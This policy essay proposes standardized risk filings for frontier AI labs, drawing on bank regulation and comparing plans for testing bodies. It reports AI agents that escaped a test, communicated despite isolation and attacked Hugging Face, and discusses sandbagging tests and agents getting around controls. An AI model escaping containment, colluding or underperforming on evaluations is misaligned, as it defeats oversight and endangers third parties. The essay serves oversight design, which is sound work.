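A standard filing for AI labs could have six parts, each guarding against a way to make the figures misleading.

| Part | What the lab reports | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Every model in use, including internal ones | The riskiest model stays off the form |
| Levels | Agents, permissions, customers and copies of weights, as averages and maximums | The lab pauses its agents just before the reporting date |
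| Shocks | Results before and after each change on a fixed list | The lab picks shocks that its models handle well |
| Method notes | The version tested, the number of runs, and the tools and computing allowed | The lab reports the best of many attempts |
| Changes of method | Any new figure next to one calculated the old way | A new method looks like a fall in risk, as at JPMorgan |
| Sign-off | The name of an executive who vouches for the answers | Nobody is responsible for an omission |

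The perimeter matters most because a model outside it doesn't appear anywhere else on the form. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that labs often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with the usual safeguards off. It had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate and reached the internet together. A form that covered only released products would have missed that model, so the perimeter should include any model a lab uses for work or testing.

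### Two invented labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, complete the form for the same quarter. The standard task is a simulated break-in at a company, and each lab tests its best public model with the safeguards that customers get.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the perimeter | 3 released, 2 internal | 2 released, 1 internal |
| Agents at work, average (maximum) | 4,000 (9,000) | 10,000 (12,000) |
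| Success on the standard task | 20% | 30% |
| Success with ten times the computing | 70% | 35% |
| Planted misbehaviour missed per 1,000 cases (after losing one monitor) | 20 (60) | 50 (70) |
| Change of method | Better tools for the agent; 15% on the standard task with the old ones | None |
| Signed by | Chief executive | Chief executive |

On the ordinary test, Lab B's model looks more dangerous, and a rule that applied at success rates of 25% or more would cover Lab B but not Lab A. With ten times the computing, Lab A's model succeeds twice as often as Lab B's. Lab A's sensitivity is 50 percentage points, compared with 5 for Lab B.

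The ranking could reverse long before an attacker uses ten times the computing. Suppose success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing, roughly as the UK's AI Security Institute found for hacking tasks. If *m* is the multiple of the normal computing budget, the success rates in percent are:

Lab A: 20 + 50 × log₁₀ *m*

Lab B: 30 + 5 × log₁₀ *m*

The two formulas give the same result when *m* is about 1.7. If a normal run costs $10, an attacker willing to spend more than $17 would do better with Lab A's model. Actual results may not rise this evenly with computing, so the form should also include a test at a smaller increase. At three times the computing, the formulas predict 44% for Lab A and 32% for Lab B. A very different result would show that the straight line is wrong.

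A large sensitivity to budget also takes fewer runs to detect than a small gap between labs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, each lab would need about 300 runs. Detecting Lab A's jump from 20% to 70% would take only about 15 runs at each budget.

### Adding up the labs

A regulator can add counts across labs, but it can't add percentages such as Lab A's 70% and Lab B's 35%. Suppose both labs rent one supplier's filter to block requests for help with serious crimes. If the filter fails, the models still refuse many of these requests on their own.

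| Per day | Lab A | Lab B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Answered with the filter working | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Answered if the filter fails | 1,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Sensitivity | 900 | 5,700 | 6,600 |

If the labs had separate filters that each failed independently on one day in 100, both would fail on the same day about once in 27 years. With a shared filter, a day with 7,000 harmful answers comes about once every 100 days. The long-run average is the same in both cases, so a regulator that saw only averages would miss the danger. The total could also count one criminal twice, because someone refused by Lab A may try Lab B.

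To find shared suppliers, the regulator needs every lab to identify them in the same way. *Regulating Systemic Risk through Transparency* (Landier and Thesmar, 2014) describes how financial firms accepted common identifiers partly because these also made it cheaper to settle trades and merge computer systems. AI labs would gain less from common identifiers, but listing their suppliers should take little work.

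Mehta would also have the regulator watch for several labs reaching a dangerous capability at about the same time. Banking regulators needed decades of reports before they could measure connections between banks, so the first few years of AI filings would probably reveal only the obvious connections between labs.

### Quarterly filings and urgent updates

Labs should file every quarter, all reporting figures for the same dates so that a regulator can add them up. But a lab could start using a much more capable model the day after it filed, so it should also update the affected rows within a few days of starting to use a new leading model, losing a safeguard on the fixed list, or discovering a serious danger.

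New York already requires filings both on a fixed schedule and when certain events occur. Transparency reports are due by the time a lab deploys a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Labs must renew their registration on a fixed schedule, and earlier if the model changes owners or the information changes materially, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Neither rule requires new risk figures when a lab starts using a more capable model internally.

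Most of the questions should stay fixed for years, as in "Risk Topography", while a few topical shocks change. Mehta would add an emergency route for revising the form between yearly reviews, for example if AI agents began copying themselves out of labs. When the regulator replaces a question, labs should answer both versions for a year. Otherwise, a real change in risk could look like the effect of new wording.

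### Public and confidential answers

Landier and Thesmar think a regulator has to choose how often to collect data, how long to wait before publishing it and how much detail to include. Publication lets outsiders find problems that officials didn't think to look for. For example, researchers using public pay data estimated that companies had backdated 18.9% of stock-option grants to top American executives between 1996 and 2005, which led to a large SEC inquiry.

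Publication can also help rivals copy a firm's methods or traders profit from a firm in trouble. Landier and Thesmar argue that a delay of six months to a year would address most of these problems. Researchers can still use data that is a couple of years old, but firms trying to avoid a risk that many others have already taken need it sooner. Publishing only totals also helps protect secrets, but firms can manipulate totals more easily than detailed lists.

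A fixed delay is less suitable for AI, because some weaknesses stay dangerous until they are fixed. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, but others may take much longer. The methods should therefore stay secret until enough of the world has moved to the newer cryptography.

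The public still learned that the weaknesses exist, that they pose no immediate threat, and that the remedy is to adopt the new standards. A filing could work the same way, with a short public notice and the details in a confidential annex. Even the date can be sensitive, so the regulator would also need the power to delay the notice.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed differential disclosure, in which labs give different information to different readers. Labs would tell only governments about their training runs and planned uses. They would share risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards with governments, other labs and independent experts. A lab would receive this shared information only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part.

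Kolt and colleagues recognized that the categories overlap, because a technique for making a model safer may also make it more capable. The cryptography findings raise a further difficulty, because they would share evidence of dangerous hacking ability with other labs, but a method for breaking widely used encryption is too dangerous to circulate that widely. The sharing rule should therefore depend on both the type of information and how much damage a leak would do.

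A workable division might be:

| Reader | What they would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | Everything on the form | Immediately |
| Labs that file, and vetted experts | Incidents and ways around safeguards | Once the affected labs have a fix |
| The public | Rounded levels, results for released models, changes of method and the signature | With each filing |
| The public | Most of the remaining details | After one or two years, unless they are still dangerous |

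Lab A might object to publishing its 70%, because criminals could use the figure to choose a model. But at $100 a run, any customer could discover Lab A's jump for less than $2,000, so secrecy would mainly protect the lab's reputation. The same figure for an internal model should stay confidential, since spies could use it to decide what to steal.

The regulator should set the publication dates in advance. *Transparency in the Financial System* (2015), a theoretical paper on banks that depend on renewing their borrowing, concludes that disclosing information about individual banks helps most during a crisis. But if a regulator discloses more only in bad times, the disclosure signals trouble, which tempts the regulator to stay silent. An AI regulator could limit this temptation by making each decision to withhold information expire after six months unless the regulator renews the decision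 with written reasons.

### Who could collect the filings

New York is probably the best place in the United States to start. DIGIT, a new office within the state's financial regulator, opened an online portal for labs on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Labs will pay the office's running costs, which matters because banks disclosed more when their supervisors had more resources. EconoTimes reported that the state's attorney general has also announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety law.

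DIGIT's power to add reporting requirements is one possible legal basis for a standard form. The registration rules also say that a lab's statement must contain "all the information required by the office", but a lab could argue that the legislature meant this narrowly, because the phrase is followed by a list of owners, addresses and contacts. The $1,000-a-day penalty for leaving false information uncorrected would not deter a large company. DIGIT would also need testing expertise that a financial regulator is unlikely to have.

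California's Office of Emergency Services already receives labs' confidential summaries. From January 2027, it must also report to the legislature each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report could include industry totals if labs used common units. The European Union's AI Office already collects model reports and is backed by the largest fines.

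To address this patchwork, Mehta proposes that the AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and other national bodies use one form and recognize one another's work, much as bank supervisors apply the Basel standards. For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, receive the reports and that the federal AI testing center, CAISI, assess them. Neither agency can compel labs to report incidents, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot.

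Narayan proposes a quicker way to connect the American states, in which New York would share labs' confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, without new legislation. This might spare labs from sending similar reports to many offices. Sharing wouldn't make the reports comparable, though, and each extra office with access would be another place they could be stolen from.

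Governments could also misuse the filings. Mehta warns that officials might use safety reports to monitor labs' capabilities, pressure labs to help intelligence services, or punish those that fall out of favour. An agency that learned of a weakness in encryption might exploit it instead of getting it fixed. Mehta would limit the permitted uses by law, keep model weights and customers' data out of the reports, and make the scheme lapse unless legislators renewed it.

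### What a figure could set off

Mehta's counterpart to a bank's capital buffer is extra testing, audits and operating restrictions, which grow when a model could do more damage, has had less testing or behaves less reliably. Mehta's imaginary Model X does badly on all three, so the lab would have to:

- restrict the systems to which the model can write
- cut its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit
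- stop giving it new users or tools
- have outsiders test it before asking for a lower risk tier

Each bad score raises the requirements separately, so a lab can't get lighter treatment by testing less.

Mehta would also tighten requirements for the whole industry when AI is advancing unusually fast. The signal would be a Capability Surge Index, which combines recent growth in the biggest labs' total ECAR (Mehta's measure of potential damage) with capability tests and benchmark trends. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide to leave requirements unchanged, as bank regulators can when credit grows faster than the economy. Requirements would ease when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

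For Labs A and B, a regulator might adopt rules like these, with invented limits:

| Reading | Response | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| A missing answer | The regulator assumes the worst plausible value | Neither |
| Sensitivity to computing above 25 points | An outside body repeats the test within a month | Lab A |
| Success above 50% under the computing shock | The lab limits computing for customers it hasn't vetted | Lab A |
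| One supplier's failure would add over 5,000 harmful answers a day | Labs using that supplier add a second safeguard | Both |
| A declared dangerous ability | Controls tighten the same day | Neither |

Mehta would base most requirements on recent averages, which a lab can't easily change with one flattering result. But averages react slowly. Suppose Lab A's success under the computing shock was 25%, 30% and 70% in the past three quarters. The average is 42%, so a limit of 50% would not apply until the next quarter, when the average would reach 57% if the latest result held. Mehta includes capability triggers to avoid this kind of delay. A regulator could avoid it for Lab A by tightening requirements when the latest result crosses the limit and relaxing them only when the average falls back below it.

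Some legislators may want stronger consequences. A proposed second version of New York's law would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could restrict the computing power AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Would the consequences spoil the figures?

If high figures triggered restrictions, labs would have a reason to report low ones, as German banks did when their estimates of default risk determined how much capital they had to hold. Firms will also change how they run the business to improve the figures they report. Landier and Thesmar cite a survey in which 78% of top executives admitted sacrificing long-term value to smooth reported earnings. A lab might similarly train its model to fail the standard hacking task while leaving its other hacking abilities intact.

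Mehta proposes gradual steps instead of a single limit. If crossing 50% cost a lab $200 million, a lab at 51% would have a strong reason to report two points less. If each point above 50% cost $4 million instead, that lab would save only $4 million by doing so. But a lab at 70% would still save $80 million by reporting 50%. The German banks' required capital also rose gradually with their estimates, and they still underreported.

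Mehta's advice is also hard to follow in full. Mehta recommends predictable increases, so that labs don't rush to beat a new limit, but also moving thresholds that labs can't easily plan around. A regulator could announce in advance how it will calculate the thresholds from industry data, although a large lab could still influence those data.

Some changes that lower the figures would be welcome. For example, if Lab A limits how much computing an unknown customer can use, its success under the shock should fall because attacks through its service really are harder.

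A good compromise is to let a lab's own figures trigger questions and outside tests, and to base burdensome restrictions on the outside results. Lab A would then gain little from reporting 40% if a tester was likely to find 70%. Removing every consequence would also make it easier for labs to be honest, but Lab A could then report 70% each quarter and carry on. The regulator would have to choose some tests at random, because otherwise a lab could avoid them by reporting low figures. The regulator could still act on a lab's own report of a dangerous ability when waiting for a tester would be reckless, though that would bring back the incentive not to look for such abilities.

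## Can disclosure stand in for testing capabilities?

The most alarming figure in Lab A's imaginary filing, its 70% success rate with ten times the computing power, came from a capability test. Without that test, a regulator comparing Lab A's 4,000 agents with the other lab's 10,000 would have wrongly worried more about the other lab. Counts of agents, permissions and copies of weights show how far a model's actions could spread, but how much harm those actions could do depends on the model's abilities, which someone still has to measure.

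### Tests without thresholds

Disclosure can replace some of the thresholds that regulators would use to judge test results, but it can't replace the tests, which produce the scores that labs disclose. A jump in a test score from 20% to 70% is informative even if nobody has decided in advance which score is dangerous.

Some dangers have no good test. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law, would have labs assess risks that include hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. In a commentary with the same title, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there is no accepted way to measure the last two. A threshold can't work without a measurement, so for these dangers it is more practical for labs to report exposure, such as what their agents may do without approval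 and how often those agents have got around controls. These disclosures don't show whether a model would escape its developer's control, but they help show how much damage it could do if it did.

### No common unit

A bank can add its losses on houses to its losses on shares because both are in dollars. A lab would have to combine deaths from a biological weapon, damage from hacking and the loss of human control over AI. California's SB 53 implies an exchange rate, since it puts 50 deaths or serious injuries on a par with $1 billion of property damage, or $20 million per person. But the choice of rate can decide which lab looks more dangerous, as two more invented labs show:

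| | Expected deaths per year | Expected damage per year | Total at $10 million per death | Total at $30 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab C | 10 | $100 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| Lab D | 2 | $250 million | $270 million | $310 million |

At California's implied rate, the two are almost equal, at $300 million and $290 million, but no rate helps much with a loss of control that might be permanent.

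The regulator doesn't have to convert every harm to a common unit, though. "Risk Topography" kept changes in value and in liquidity as separate numbers, and a filing for AI labs could likewise give each kind of harm its own column, which the regulator could add up across labs. Without a common unit, the regulator couldn't give each lab a meaningful overall score or base a capital requirement on one, but most of the form would still be usable.

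### A short history without disasters

Suppose five labs have each operated for four years without causing a catastrophe. Even if each lab had a 14% chance of causing one in any given year, the group would still have about a 5% chance of a record this clean. The record therefore can't rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

Near misses provide more data. After its models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. If every lab reported such escapes, a regulator could see whether they were becoming more common. But it still wouldn't know whether to expect one catastrophe for every 100 escapes or for every 100,000.

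That is a serious problem for an insurer, who has to set a price. It matters less for a sensitivity, because a lab can measure it by experiment. A long history doesn't guarantee a reliable model either, since banks had years of data on market prices and their VaR models still failed in the financial crisis.

### People who can't sell

If a bank's figures get worse, its shareholders can sell and its lenders can charge more, which economists call market discipline. But if a criminal uses a lab's model to shut down a hospital, the patients can't put this pressure on the lab because they hold none of its shares or debt. The lab also has set aside no capital to compensate them.

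Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that markets could act on better information anyway. Insurers can charge careless firms more, auditors can withhold their approval, large buyers can set conditions, and investors can examine a company before they put money into it. All of them need facts they can compare from one company to the next, so Tomei and colleagues recommend standardized disclosure. They describe how an investor values an AI project with a formula:

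risk-adjusted value = *E* − λσ

*E* is the expected financial return, σ is its standard deviation, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If *E* is 100, σ is 50 and λ is 0.5, the investor values the project at 75. In their model, λ also depends on *I*, the gap between what the company knows and what investors know:

λ = λ₀ × e^(*sI*)

Ignorance makes investors cautious if *s* is positive and reckless if it is negative. With *I* at 1, an *s* of 0.5 lowers the value from 75 to 59, while an *s* of −0.5 raises it to 85. Disclosure that closed the gap would bring either value back to 75, so the model doesn't predict whether disclosure would increase or reduce investment in AI companies.

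It also leaves out harm to strangers, unless someone makes the lab pay for it. Harm the lab doesn't pay for changes neither *E* nor σ, no matter how large it is or how clearly the lab discloses it. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that their expected return excludes such harm by default, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

Their four case studies all come from outside AI:

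- Insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, and owners responded with improvements such as new roofs.
- Zoom, the video-calling company, hired outside security firms after criticism of its encryption, and then strengthened it.
- NASA's strict purchasing standards pushed its suppliers to make more reliable equipment for the Apollo missions.
- BP lost 55% of its market value after its 2010 oil spill. Investors pressed it to disclose more, and it later committed $5 billion a year to renewable energy.

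The buildings are the most convincing case, because the insurer pays for storm damage and has long records of storms. An AI insurer would not pay for a biological attack on strangers, and would have no long record of such attacks. Tomei and colleagues also warn that many industries rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims across those industries at once. Zoom's flaws threatened its own users, who could leave. NASA was practically the only customer for moon rockets, and its own astronauts were on board. BP's investors acted after the spill, and in 2025 the company reversed much of its move into renewables.

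Together, the cases suggest that markets respond to a risk when it falls on a product's buyers or insurers, but they give little reason to expect the same response when it falls on everyone else. Governments are unusual buyers because they are also responsible for public safety. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation, so a lab without one could lose valuable contracts.

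Legislators could also create some of the missing capital. Under a 1957 law, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. A similar fund for AI would give each lab a reason to read its rivals' filings, since it would help pay for their accidents. But the nuclear law also caps what operators owe, so it doesn't settle who would pay for the worst accidents. Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would bring in outside capital, but the event that triggers the payout may not match the actual losses.

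### When there is no warning

Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from never solving the Zero Energy test to solving it on every completed run. If a real catastrophe followed the same pattern, a lab might cause one just a quarter after reporting zero cases.

Disclosure can't replace capability testing. Somebody has to test a new model before it becomes widely available and have the power to hold it back. Testing before release also has a gap, because a model can do damage inside a lab before anyone plans to release it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If filings covered internal models, testers would at least know that those models exist.

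### Who would do the testing?

The US government has already held back AI models without a settled procedure for doing so. In June 2026, its export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI later changed its Sol model at officials' request, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's actions excessive. An executive order that month was milder. It provided for up to 30 days of government access before release and did not authorize mandatory licensing, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

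By mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed about who should conduct the examinations and who should have the final say.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an AI testing body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. The new body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier. At first, labs would submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write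 its own, which labs would not see in advance.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough, which disclosure can't do. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a lab loses customers and may lose investors if it spends longer on safety, so each lab has a reason to hurry even if all of them can see the danger. But labs would probably slow down only if they could tell that their rivals were too, and regularly disclosed figures on computing and automated research would help them check.

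Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. An independent regulator would report to the SEC, but the report left unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that a draft order for a self-regulatory body had circulated within the administration and then stalled.

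Under OpenAI's plan, the federal testing center CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. The lab would decide what to do, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty. Khan notes that CAISI's capacity therefore limits how strong the requirement is. If five labs each released a model every two months, and CAISI had one team that needed three weeks per model, it could evaluate about 17 of the 30 models in a year. The other 13 would be released without a CAISI evaluation.

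OpenAI's plan gives nobody the power to veto a release, so it relies heavily on readers reacting to what labs publish. Khan thinks transparency is the part Congress could set up soonest, but it would need fixed fields, a schedule, a place to file and someone to settle disputes over redactions. She also wants labs to file a full confidential copy. Her main worry is that Congress could displace state laws on the same risks, as OpenAI wants, before the federal tests exist, which would leave neither system working.

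Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the aviation model, in which aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under the proposal, a government agency could block a model or withdraw one already in use. Penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and increase for repeat violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic (2026) adds that compliance should not by itself protect a lab from liability under state law.

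| Plan | Who tests | Can anyone stop a release? | What it needs from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not at first; later, a model must pass | Early notice of internal models; proof that rivals are slowing down |
| Bessent | A regulator reporting to the SEC | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | CAISI, with certified outside assessors | No | Comparable public findings, since publicity is the main pressure |
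| Anthropic | Qualified third parties | Yes, a government agency | Evidence good enough to justify a block, and updates after release |

A regulator with the power to block releases will sometimes block a safe model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would limit the harm from such mistakes by making decisions temporary and, where possible, reversible. A regulator can lift a mistaken block after a month, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. This is a good reason to let regulators delay a release briefly on incomplete evidence, especially if the model's weights will be public.

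*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies more on disclosure than these plans do. It combines minimum federal safety standards with regular, confidential reports on how far labs have automated AI research. States could still set stricter rules, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Who should control the tester?

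Industry funding would let a new body pay enough to hire good engineers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates their market pay at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. But a tester that relies on labs for money has a reason to please them, as the rating agencies did before the financial crisis.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate three jobs. Neutral money would pay for writing the standards, labs would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Their other advice includes:

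- Put funding and access to models, including internal ones, in the same multiyear agreement, so that a lab can't quietly withdraw either.
- Decide before the first secret finding who will see what, with public ratings, confidential findings for the lab and classified details for the government.
- Certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day, and admit that early results are provisional.
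- Give seats to allied governments and public interest groups.

The advice on access addresses a problem METR had at Anthropic, which dropped a planned check midway through the work. The advice on secrecy looks more urgent now that OpenAI and Anthropic have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A body with access to every lab's unreleased models would also be an obvious target for spies.

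Thomas instead proposes funding through a levy on companies that provide computing power. Labs would then pay indirectly, and no single lab could threaten to stop paying, so the budget would be better protected than with voluntary contributions. He would also give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Keeping industry money away from the people who write the standards is the safer choice, since writing standards needs far less computing than testing does.

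It also matters which agency supervises a body like FINRA. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies, which seems too strong because Thomas describes a similar arrangement for the electricity grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats, and would build the supervisor around CAISI.

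A private regulator also raises a constitutional problem. The Cato Institute points out that the more power such a body has over unwilling companies, the more closely the government must supervise it, which can bring back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Thomas accepts that a public agency would have to approve every rule, and he wants the agency to be able to write its own if the private body fails to respond adequately to a request.

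Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* makes a related complaint about Google's version of the FINRA idea, which Google published before Hassabis's essay. The complaint is that by proposing rules for frontier AI, Google also helps define which harms count as AI problems.

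Finance offers some support for Steele, though public agencies fail too. FINRA and its predecessor never caught Bernard Madoff's fraud, although his brokerage was a member. The SEC also missed it, despite repeated tips. Two overseers are more useful if they don't depend on the same information. If labs sent their filings directly to the public agency, it could notice when the industry's own body was going easy on one of them, instead of having to rely on that body's account.
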